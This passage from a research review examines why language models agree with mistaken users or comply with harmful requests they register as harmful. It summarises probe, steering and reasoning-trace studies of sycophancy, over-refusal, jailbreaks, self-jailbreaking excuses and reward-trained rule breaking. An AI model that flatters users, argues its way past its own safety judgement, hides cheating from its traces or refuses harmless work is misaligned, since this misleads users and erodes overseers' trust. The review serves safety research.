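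Failed retrieval could also explain much of the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their probe read activations from text that already contained the candidate answer. Gemma may have recognised "Volvo Buses" in that text but failed to retrieve it when it wrote "BMW". If so, the model had not registered the right answer when it replied, so the error is hard to count as a knowing-doing gap.

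Retrieval would also explain why Park and colleagues found so little difference between model and probe on knowledge tests, since the model does not have to recall the answer when the options are listed. It does not explain the errors on TruthfulQA, where the right answer was in the prompt and the model chose another. Those errors are better candidates for a knowing-doing gap, provided that the probe detected something the model had registered and did not just learn which kinds of answer the benchmark marks as correct.

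## Does a model that agrees with a mistaken user still register the right answer?

No user in those tests pushed the model toward a wrong answer. Chatbot users often state a belief before asking about it, and models often agree with mistaken beliefs, even on questions the models answer correctly when asked neutrally. This is a form of sycophancy, a shift in a model's answer toward what the user appears to believe or want, beyond what the evidence warrants. For example, a user might write that she believes the capital of Australia is Sydney and ask whether she is right. A model that names Canberra in other conversations may agree with her.

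Whether this is a knowing-doing gap depends on what the model registers while it processes her message. It may register that Sydney is wrong and agree anyway. Her opinion may instead lead it to retrieve "Sydney" when it would otherwise have retrieved "Canberra", so the right answer plays no part in the reply. Or the model may treat her statement as evidence, as it would a line from an encyclopaedia, and give it too much weight. Experiments support each explanation.

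### Registering the error and agreeing anyway

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues for the claim in the title using tests on 12 open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The evidence concerns attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads, and the largest models in the study have 5,120.

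Pandey gave each model trivia questions in the form "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?", with a wrong X in some prompts and a right one in others. The importance of a head was then

$$w = \lVert \bar{o}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{o}_{\text{right}} \rVert$$

where $\bar{o}$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, averaged over prompts with a wrong or a right opinion. A large $w$ means that the head's output changes when the user is mistaken. Pandey ranked the heads again on a task with no user opinion, in which the model judged whether statements about other trivia questions were true or false. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, when chance would give about one. Across the 12 models, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

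Pandey calls the true-or-false task "factual lying", although the model doesn't lie in it. Seven of the models also received prompts with instructions to lie. The top heads for that task overlapped less with those for sycophancy, by 25% to 74%.

The overlap seems to depend on correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the number of shared heads in Gemma 2 2B fell from 13 to 5. A probe trained to distinguish mistaken users from correct ones could also distinguish false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in the smallest.

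To see what the shared heads do, Pandey set their outputs to zero. Gemma 2 2B then agreed with 81% of wrong opinions, up from 28%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. But in Qwen3 8B, the same intervention reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages made no clear difference, which Pandey attributes to other heads performing the same function. A broader intervention had a larger effect in large models. It removed the direction that separates mistaken users from correct ones throughout the residual stream, which raised agreement from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma 2 27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B.

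If removing a signal makes a model agree more with mistaken users, that is good evidence that the model uses the signal when it resists them. It is weaker evidence about the cases in which the model agrees, where the signal may have been weak or missing. Pandey computed the averages over all the prompts with wrong opinions, whatever the model answered, and Gemma 2 2B disagreed with most of those opinions. The questions were also apparently not limited to ones the model could answer, so it may sometimes have agreed because it didn't know the right answer.

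Qwen3 8B comes closer to agreeing with a mistaken user while still registering the right answer. It agreed with every wrong opinion in one of the tests, yet its activations differed between mistaken and correct users. However, it scored only 50% on the true-or-false statements. A model that answers "yes" or "true" to every prompt could produce both the agreement and the 50% score, so the user's opinion may have had no influence on its answers.

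Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a point where later layers override an earlier preference. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the difference between runs that ended in agreement and runs that ended in disagreement peaked some way before the last layer, then shrank. In Llama 3.1 70B it was largest at the last layer, with no sign of an override. Even in the smaller models, a difference between the two groups of runs doesn't show that the model favoured the right answer before it agreed with the user.

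The training results support Pandey's explanation better. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B but different later training. It agreed with only 3.5% of wrong opinions, compared with 39% for the older version, yet its two top-72 lists still shared 51 heads, compared with 57 in the older version. Pandey then trained Mistral 7B to prefer replies that correct the user, which cut its agreement from 28% to 2%. The AUROC of the probe for mistaken users, tested on true and false statements, only fell from 0.844 to 0.836. Since the model agreed far less after training but its activations separated truth from falsehood about as well as before, poor detection of errors was probably not the main reason it had agreed.

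### An opinion that changes which answer is retrieved

If a model settled on the right answer and then overrode it, the right answer should rank first at some layer and fall behind another option later. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", in which the suggested answer was always wrong. They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model favoured each option at each layer.

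In the first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out. Between layers 16 and 19, the model began to favor the right answer if the user had stated no opinion, and the user's answer if they had. When the user had stated an opinion, the model didn't develop a strong preference for the right answer at any layer, so despite the paper's title, there was no clear preference for later layers to override. The model may still have registered the right answer in a form that the logit lens can't read.

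Wang and colleagues found that seven models of similar size agreed with wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so they are not conditional gap rates. Some of the seven, such as OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B, are older models that were not trained as chat assistants.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, dealt with this problem by keeping only science and medicine questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the letters or the texts of the options. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer on 32.8% of these questions. If a correct answer to the neutral prompt counts as recognition, this is a conditional gap rate, though a generous one, since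 one opinion out of three was enough.

The main experiment compares three runs on the same question. In the paper's example, helium is the right answer and hydrogen is the wrong one.

| Run | User's opinion | Helium's letter | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | D | D (helium) |
| Opinion | B | D | B (hydrogen) |
| Swapped labels | None | B | B (helium) |

The model's answer letter changed from D to B in both altered runs, but only one of them contained an opinion. Comparing the two let the researchers distinguish how the model processes the opinion from how it ordinarily finds an answer. They copied the last token's vector from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference shifted back toward D.

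In the run with swapped labels, the copied vector had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect at layer 17, so Llama retrieves its answer from layer 17 onward. In the run with an opinion, the effect began to rise around layer 12. Information about the user's opinion had reached the last token several layers before any answer did, and it influenced which answer the model then retrieved.

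Chen and colleagues traced this early influence to a small set of attention heads, which they call opinion heads. When they replaced the outputs of four of these heads with those from the plain run, Llama gave the user's answer on 13.5% of the questions, down from 100%. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, replacing ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6% and 23.0%. Removing a head is a cruder intervention, because the head may have other functions. But removing a single head raised Llama's accuracy by up to 44 points when the user gave a wrong opinion, and lowered its accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6.

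In each of three variations, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the original test. In the first, the question had no answer options; in the second, the user objected after the model had already answered; in the third, the user described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying the output of a later head that retrieves answers.

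Probes on these heads give the most direct evidence of whether the model still registers the right answer. The opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one. The later retrieval heads encoded the correct answer when the prompt included no opinion, and the user's answer when it did. The probes found no sign in these heads that the model had retrieved the right answer and then set it aside.

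But the probes read only the output of selected heads at the last token, so the right answer could still be registered elsewhere. In the plain run, the retrieval heads move information from the correct option to the last token. So when the user has said "hydrogen", the model may still mark "helium" as correct at that option but fail to move this information to the last token, where it writes its reply. That would resemble the failures to recall stored facts that Calderon and colleagues described, except that the model would have registered the right answer in the same run. A probe on the tokens of the answer options could test this.

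Chen and colleagues suspect that the heads Pandey found respond to truthfulness rather than to the user's opinion. Every prompt in Pandey's comparison contained an opinion, either right or wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without one. Both findings may be correct, because registering that hydrogen is the wrong answer is different from retrieving the right one, helium. Chen and colleagues studied only runs in which the model ended up agreeing with the user, but they looked for the correct answer in those runs, not for a signal that the user was mistaken.

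The opinion heads were partly in place before Llama had any training as an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest were the same in the base model, but assistant training more than doubled the opinion heads' average effect, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 would fully restore the original answer. The retrieval heads' effect stayed at about 0.12. The increase for the opinion heads fits with other evidence that human ratings used in training favor agreement.

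### When the user only expresses doubt

The mechanism changes when the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without proposing another answer. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were also in the top ten when the user named an answer. Several of the other six strongly encoded the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer.

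This looks more like registering the right answer and abandoning it. But the model had just written that answer, so the heads may have picked it up from the conversation. The behaviour also varies widely between models. Doubt alone changed 38.6% of Llama's correct answers, 10.7% of Mistral's and 0.8% of Gemma's, too few to analyse.

Agreement may also differ internally in other ways. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a Gemma 2 model to be agreeable out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A probe distinguished the three motives perfectly from the model's activations, while a model that judged only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. The study did not test whether Gemma registered the right answer in any of the three cases.

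### Giving a claim too much weight

Models should also change their answers in response to some of the information that users and documents supply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of this ordinary updating. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model multiple-choice questions it had already answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong option to each question, and varied who made the claim.

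The models followed false claims from every kind of source. An expert, a reference work or a lookup tool's result changed their answers much more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's option. However, an unsupported claim was more persuasive from the user than from a neutral third party.

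These results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who found that a user's claimed expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4% in any of their small models. The models' activations hardly differed between intermediate and advanced users. Wang and colleagues also found that agreement was 13.6% higher on average with "I believe" than with "they believe", which is harder to explain as a response to evidence. Newer and larger models may be better at judging how much weight to give a source's credentials.

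Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against a calculated attempt to win approval, but a habit of agreeing learned in training could persist no matter who reads the answer. In both cases, they also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have reduced any attempt to please.

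Models that resisted users also tended to resist good information. In a test where half the claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the claim, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to credible sources.

To see whether the two behaviours share internal parts, Shapira and colleagues removed individual weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers estimated how much less likely a sycophantic reply would become without a given weight $w$:

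$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the reply a lower probability. Out of billions of weights, they excluded those that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest average scores. The models then gave in to users less and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, even when the corrections were right.

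When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from external sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but many are specific to one or the other.

When a model revises its answer in response to a user's claim, its reply may match what it now registers. If so, the model erred in weighing the claim, and there is no knowing-doing gap. Shapira and colleagues did not test whether models still register their original answer after revising it.

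### How sure was the model to begin with?

A model should be easier to persuade when it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by having models answer each ten-option question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4. They calculated the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of attempts in which the model chose option $a$. If it always chooses the same option, $H$ is 0. An even split between two options gives an $H$ of 1. The researchers then had the model choose from four of the options, after which a simulated user suggested a different, wrong one. The table shows how often models switched to it.

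| | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven-model average, $H = 0$** | 29.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| **Seven-model average, $H > 0$** | 39.6% | 35.1% | 37.6% | 29.9% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, $H = 0$** | 24.9% | 24.3% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, $H > 0$** | 48.2% | 54.5% | 77.2% | 53.6% |
| **GPT-5.4, $H = 0$** | 16.6% | 9.8% | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| **GPT-5.4, $H > 0$** | 18.1% | 16.3% | 21.9% | 29.9% |

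Uncertainty accounts for some of the switching, especially for Llama, but only a small part of the average rate. Leaving out every question on which a model had varied its answer lowers the seven-model average by 2 to 3 percentage points in each subject. The drop is larger in some cases, such as GPT-5.4 on business questions, where the rate falls from 20.4% to 13.9%.

Guo and colleagues call the switches at $H = 0$ pure sycophancy. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and they did not restrict the test to correct answers, so some of the switches replaced one wrong answer with another. The cases that matter most for a knowing-doing gap are those in which the model had consistently given the right answer, and the published rates do not separate them from the others.

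### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One test could combine the existing methods. It would use only questions that a model answers correctly every time in many attempts, which removes most cases of ignorance and uncertainty. Some prompts would attribute a wrong claim to the user, and others to a stranger or a reference work with the same stated record of accuracy. Researchers would train two probes on neutral prompts about other questions, one to read the correct answer and one to detect a false claim. They would then apply both probes at every layer and token, and compare runs where the model agreed with the wrong claim to runs where it resisted.

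If models register the error and agree anyway, the signal of a false claim should be present in runs that end in agreement, and strengthening that signal should make them agree less often. If the opinion changes what the model retrieves, the right answer should be missing from the last token in those runs and return when the researchers block the opinion heads. If models give claims too much weight, their internal preference should shift toward the claimed answer no matter who makes the claim. Any further shift when the user makes it would be specific to the user.

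More than one of these results could occur in the same model. The opinion heads might carry claims from any source. If they do, the change in retrieval would explain why models update too much. Blocking the same heads when the false claim comes from a textbook would test this.

The answer may also depend on model size. Much of the detailed causal evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and two of Pandey's findings, the effect of disabling the shared heads and the sign of a late override, did not hold at 70 billion parameters. In these studies, the evidence on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and the Claude models consists only of their replies.

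Nearly all of the tests also use short questions with one correct answer, so their findings about facts may not apply to other kinds of agreement. Pandey found that many of the same heads were active on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but that they wrote a direction nearly unrelated to the one for factual errors. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that removing their 1,000 weights affected excessive praise or the uncritical validation of a user's personal judgements. A model may therefore use a different mechanism when it goes along with a user's account of her own life than when it accepts a wrong answer about the capital of Australia.

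## Do models comply with requests they recognise as harmful?

If a model recognises that a request is harmful and complies anyway, a missing fact or skill is an unlikely explanation. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests, and refusing, unlike naming Australia's capital, doesn't require the model to retrieve a fact. Models also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

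### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for both mistakes inside three open chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B). Chat software adds a few markers after each user message to show that the model's reply comes next. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last of these markers. At both positions, the residual stream can contain information from the whole request.

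At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared these two averages with the activations for the model's mistakes, which were the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless requests it refused. At the last token of the request, most of the accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and most of the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless one. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and the mistakes grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept.

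The requests came from several collections, so some of the grouping may reflect style or topic. The reversal makes this less likely, because the same requests grouped differently at the two positions. A stricter test would keep the wording nearly constant, as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) does. It uses pairs of similarly worded requests, only one of which is harmful in each pair, and five versions of one task that differ mainly in how bad the user's intent is.

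Zhao and colleagues then tested the two signals by steering. They subtracted the harmless reference point from the harmful one, which gave a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly unrelated. Adding either one to harmless requests could make Llama 3 refuse almost all of them, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

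To tell the two apart, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so judging a request harmful no longer meant replying with a word of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the models use the harmfulness direction when they judge a request. It is less clear that the refusal direction leaves the judgement unchanged, because it may push a model toward the word "No" regardless of that judgement.

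### A guard built on the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues turned the signal into a filter called Latent Guard, which scores each request as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}})\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $h_\ell$ is the vector at the last token of the request after layer $\ell$, and the two $\mu$ terms are the reference points. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful examples. The filter needs only 100 examples of each kind and uses vectors the model already computes.

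The table compares it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model from Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each column covers requests that the named model had handled wrongly, and the figures show how often each filter classified them correctly.

| Requests and filter | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard** | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| **Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3** | 45.5% | 37.3% | 59.4% |
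| **Harmless but refused: Latent Guard** | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| **Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3** | 84.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **Harmful, reworded persuasively: Latent Guard** | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| **Harmful, reworded persuasively: Llama Guard 3** | 0% | 6.8% | 17.8% |

The first row also indicates how often a model had registered the harm in a request it accepted. Llama 2 nearly always had, but Llama 3 and Qwen2 had in only a little over half of cases. Their other failures look more like failures to recognise the harm, unless the score missed a signal that was there. Most of the harmless requests that the models refused had registered as harmless, even though many contained violent words. A model that refuses such requests might also turn away someone who mentions suicide.

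These percentages are shares of the failures, so they are not conditional gap rates. The three models refused 96% to 100% of one standard set of plainly harmful requests, so their conditional gap rates on that set would be very low.

The rates may be higher for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do what it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, as in a knowing-doing gap. Persuasive rewording sometimes reduced the harmfulness signal as well, so the model registered the request as harmless. The two kinds of jailbreak may therefore need different defences.

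The harmfulness signal also remained after training that removed refusals. When Zhao and colleagues trained the models on examples of compliance, the models accepted new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. Pandey's training against sycophancy likewise changed Mistral 7B's behaviour but left its signal for users' errors largely intact. *HARC* (2026) also reports separate directions for harm and refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions differ most in the late layers, and the paper finds the same structure in five model families.

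Latent Guard did worse on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught about a third of the unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but flagged 64.7% of the safe ones. One reason may be that models represent different kinds of harm differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm. The corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89.

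On a test set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 50.9% of messages about self-harm. After the researchers added a few examples of such messages to its harmful reference point, it caught 92.1%. These results cover only unsafe messages, so the added examples may also have caused more false alarms.

### Reasoning traces that argue a harm away

A reasoning model may write in its trace that a request is harmful and then comply. Two studies from October 2025 use the term "self-jailbreaking" for traces in which a model reasons its way out of refusing.

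Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models that had learned to reason by training on harmless problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They gave each model 313 undisguised harmful requests and had another model rate the answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). With a fairly strict cut-off of 2, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% after it.

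Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find traces containing an excuse for complying. The excuse might be that the user was testing a company's security, or that the question was hypothetical, when nothing in the request suggested either. They labelled 250 traces by hand to check GPT-5's work. It found 93.0% of the traces that contained an excuse, and 93.9% of the traces it flagged did contain one.

Excuses appeared before 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, and more than 85% of the traces with an excuse also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked directly whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of the requests. If that answer counts as recognition, every model had a conditional gap rate of at least 58%. But all the requests in this test were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have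 scored 100%. The direct question also drew attention to the harm, as the separate quiz about rotten food did in the NetHack study.

Yong and Bach then examined how the excuses affected the internal activations of one model, s1.1-7B, which had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. They built one direction in the activations for perceived harm and another for compliance, and measured both before and after each excuse in 102 traces.

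| Sentence in the trace | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Excuse** | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| **Rewritten without an excuse** | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Since the rest of the trace was the same up to that point, the excuse probably caused the change. Strengthening the perceived-harm signal just after an excuse also brought back refusals. The model may therefore have registered the harm at first, but less strongly by the time it answered. This is closer to what Chen and colleagues found in sycophancy, where the user's opinion changed what the model retrieved, than to a model that fully registers the harm and complies anyway.

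*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection for testing resistance to jailbreaks. One model judged whether each final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning trace identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, the model had identified the risk in its trace before complying. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%.

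These figures can't be compared directly with Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, because the prompts were different and Mao and colleagues also counted traces that planned to answer with a warning. Mao and colleagues' figures are again shares of failures, not conditional gap rates.

Both studies reduced the failures through further training. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 examples plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety, and it then refused more than 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. About 37% of the traces behind its safe answers still contained an excuse. An excuse in a trace is therefore not enough to make a model comply, and counting excuses alone would greatly overstate the number of failures.

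Mao and colleagues trained models on traces they had corrected from the point where the model noticed the risk. In one version they rewrote the rest of the trace, and in the other they kept it and added a passage in which the model checks its own reasoning. With the rewritten traces, Qwen3-32B's harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%. Its score on competition mathematics problems stayed about the same, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 65.7% to 62.4%.

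The second version worked best when the models learned only from the check and the answer, not from the flawed reasoning before them. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 22.4% when it learned from the whole trace.

### What the excuses say

In the five models that Mao and colleagues classified, answering with a warning attached accounted for 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks, and reinterpreting the user's intent as harmless accounted for another 37% to 41%. A warning does little good if the answer still contains what the user needs to do harm. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) therefore classes a reply as harmful if it gives usable harmful help, with or without a warning. It also records whether the reply acknowledges the harm, but does not treat the acknowledgement as evidence of what the model registered internally.

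Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, sorted 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces into 16 categories. Five of these describe ways of getting past a refusal:

| Category | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| **Refusal suppression** | Recognises the need to refuse, then continues anyway |
| **Constraint reframing** | Presents the request as one that the rules allow |
| **Performative safety** | Adds a warning while giving harmful help |
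| **Intent rationalisation** | Gives the user a harmless motive |
| **Persona adoption** | Takes on a role that is free of the usual limits |

Other categories cover planning the harmful task, concealing it, acknowledging a risk, and weighing the ethics without deciding. The researchers chose only traces that an earlier project had labelled wholly or partly harmful, so the dataset can't show how often models produce harmful traces. Human annotators labelled 691 sentences and agreed fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set.

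Some labels depend on what the model does next. A sentence saying that an activity is illegal is labelled as acknowledging a risk if the model goes on to refuse, but as performative safety if it complies. These labels help describe how a trace turns harmful, but they can't be used to test whether recognising a risk leads to refusal, because whether a sentence counts as recognition already depends on the outcome.

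Refusal suppression is the clearest knowing-doing gap of the five, because the model states in its trace what it should do and then does something else. After intent rationalisation or constraint reframing, the model concludes in its trace that helping is acceptable and answers accordingly. These cases still fit the definition of a gap because the model recognised the harm earlier, but the error lies in its reasoning between that recognition and the answer. Gemma's bandit games and Claude's stock orders included similar errors.

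Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what models write when training rewards them for breaking a rule they have learned. They taught copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the original model and the copies for answering harmful requests written in a particular style, and penalised them for answering the same requests when they were worded ordinarily.

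Halfway through this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the rewarded style, and the copies gave them to 60%. By the end, the two rates were about the same. Reminding the copies of their constitution did not bring their rate of harmful answers close to the earlier level.

The traces still differed. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the copies generated arguments that their rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was small or a crime was not violent. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The copies had learned from the constitution to discuss the rules, and they kept doing so after they learned to break them. Khursheed and colleagues tested only one model and deliberately rewarded the harmful behaviour, so their percentages do not show how common such reasoning is in released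 models.

### How far is a trace evidence of recognition?

If a model's reasoning trace mentions harm, the model has at least produced text about harm. Whether this counts as the model recognising the harm but not acting on it also depends on whether the trace influenced the answer, and whether the reasons given in it did.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested the first of these in four open models. For each of 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline, a model wrote five traces and then five answers after each trace. The researchers scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model writes two traces for a request, then always refuses after one and always complies after the other. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 across all answers but 0 among the answers that follow either trace, so the choice of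 trace explains all the variation.

Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models, to an average standard deviation of only 0.003 for gpt-oss-20b. This shows that the decision is not always settled before the trace begins. But a finished trace often ends by stating whether the model will help, so its influence on the answer is not surprising.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where the decision forms by keeping only the start of a trace and having the model write the rest again, ten times for each starting length. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome depended strongly on the trace. The outcome became settled gradually in gpt-oss-20b, but often after the first sentence in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

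The opening sentence of a reasoning trace did not need to contain a reason to affect whether the model complied. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the same two openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. Small differences in phrasing clearly affected the answer. Later text in such a trace about harm or the user's motives may only elaborate a choice that the opening had already made likely.

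*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) gives further reasons for caution about reasoning traces. It cites work showing that researchers can often decode the final answer to easier reasoning problems from the activations at the first few tokens, so later reasoning may partly rationalise an answer the model has already reached. It also cites several studies in which traces did not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

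Reasoning traces can contain invented reasons, such as the assumption by Yong and Bach's models that a user was a security tester, and can also omit reasons. Khursheed and colleagues describe an experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026) in which models trained to oppose cheating later learned to cheat for rewards. These models produced more self-justifying reasoning and more cheating that did not appear in their traces.

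An invented reason can still influence the answer, as the excuses in Yong and Bach's experiment did. Yong and Bach also have stronger evidence than a trace alone that the model had registered the harm, because their steering experiment shows that a harm signal could change what the model did next.

A model may register that a request is harmful without mentioning it in its trace. After its harmful training, the original gpt-oss-20b still refused nearly all harmful requests in ordinary wording, but it often treated those in the rewarded style as routine problems to solve. It may have failed to register the harm in that style, or registered it and learned not to write about it. Khursheed and colleagues examined only what the models wrote and did, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to agents that break a rule without mentioning it, though many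 agents state the rule before breaking it.

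## Do AI agents break rules they can state?

Researchers can also ask a model about its values or past actions and compare the answers with its behavior. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for values in *Knowing But Not Doing*, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, which includes security, achievement, power and benevolence.

Ten models rated how closely each of 40 short descriptions in a standard questionnaire matched them. The models also chose what to do in situations drawn from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each situation came with five multiple-choice questions, and each question's four options expressed different values. The researchers recruited 55 people in the United States for a shorter version of the same test and analysed the answers of the 47 who passed its attention checks.

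Huang and colleagues then correlated each value's score on the questionnaire with how often the models or people chose its options. A correlation of 1 would mean that choices followed the stated priorities perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.32 on average for the models and 0.41 for people, which the paper calls a "knowledge-action gap". Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference between models and people means little.

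A weak correlation doesn't show that the models acted against their values. In one of the posts, a separated parent objects that the father of their three-year-old is introducing the boy to a new partner without discussing it first. One option is to insist on being consulted about all future plans, and another is to meet the father and clarify what they had agreed. Meeting him is sensible advice whatever the adviser values most. The ten models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher, and with people's average choices at 0.99, so the choices may mostly reflect which options are good advice.

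A second experiment in the same paper tests the gap between knowing and doing more directly. Four models correctly picked the option that expressed a named value 88.7% of the time. When asked to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, they chose that option slightly less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the largest drop, 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for the value "achievement". The conditional gap rate, the share of correctly identified options that a model then failed to choose, reached 10%. Even this may overstate the failure, since a person who strongly values achievement doesn't always put it first.

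In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) gave models a simpler choice. Each model stated its inclination toward a value, then chose between an action that agreed with the value and one that went against it. But a model can put one value ahead of another without doing wrong, so neither study shows models doing something they had said was forbidden.

### Overlooking, reinterpreting or overriding a rule

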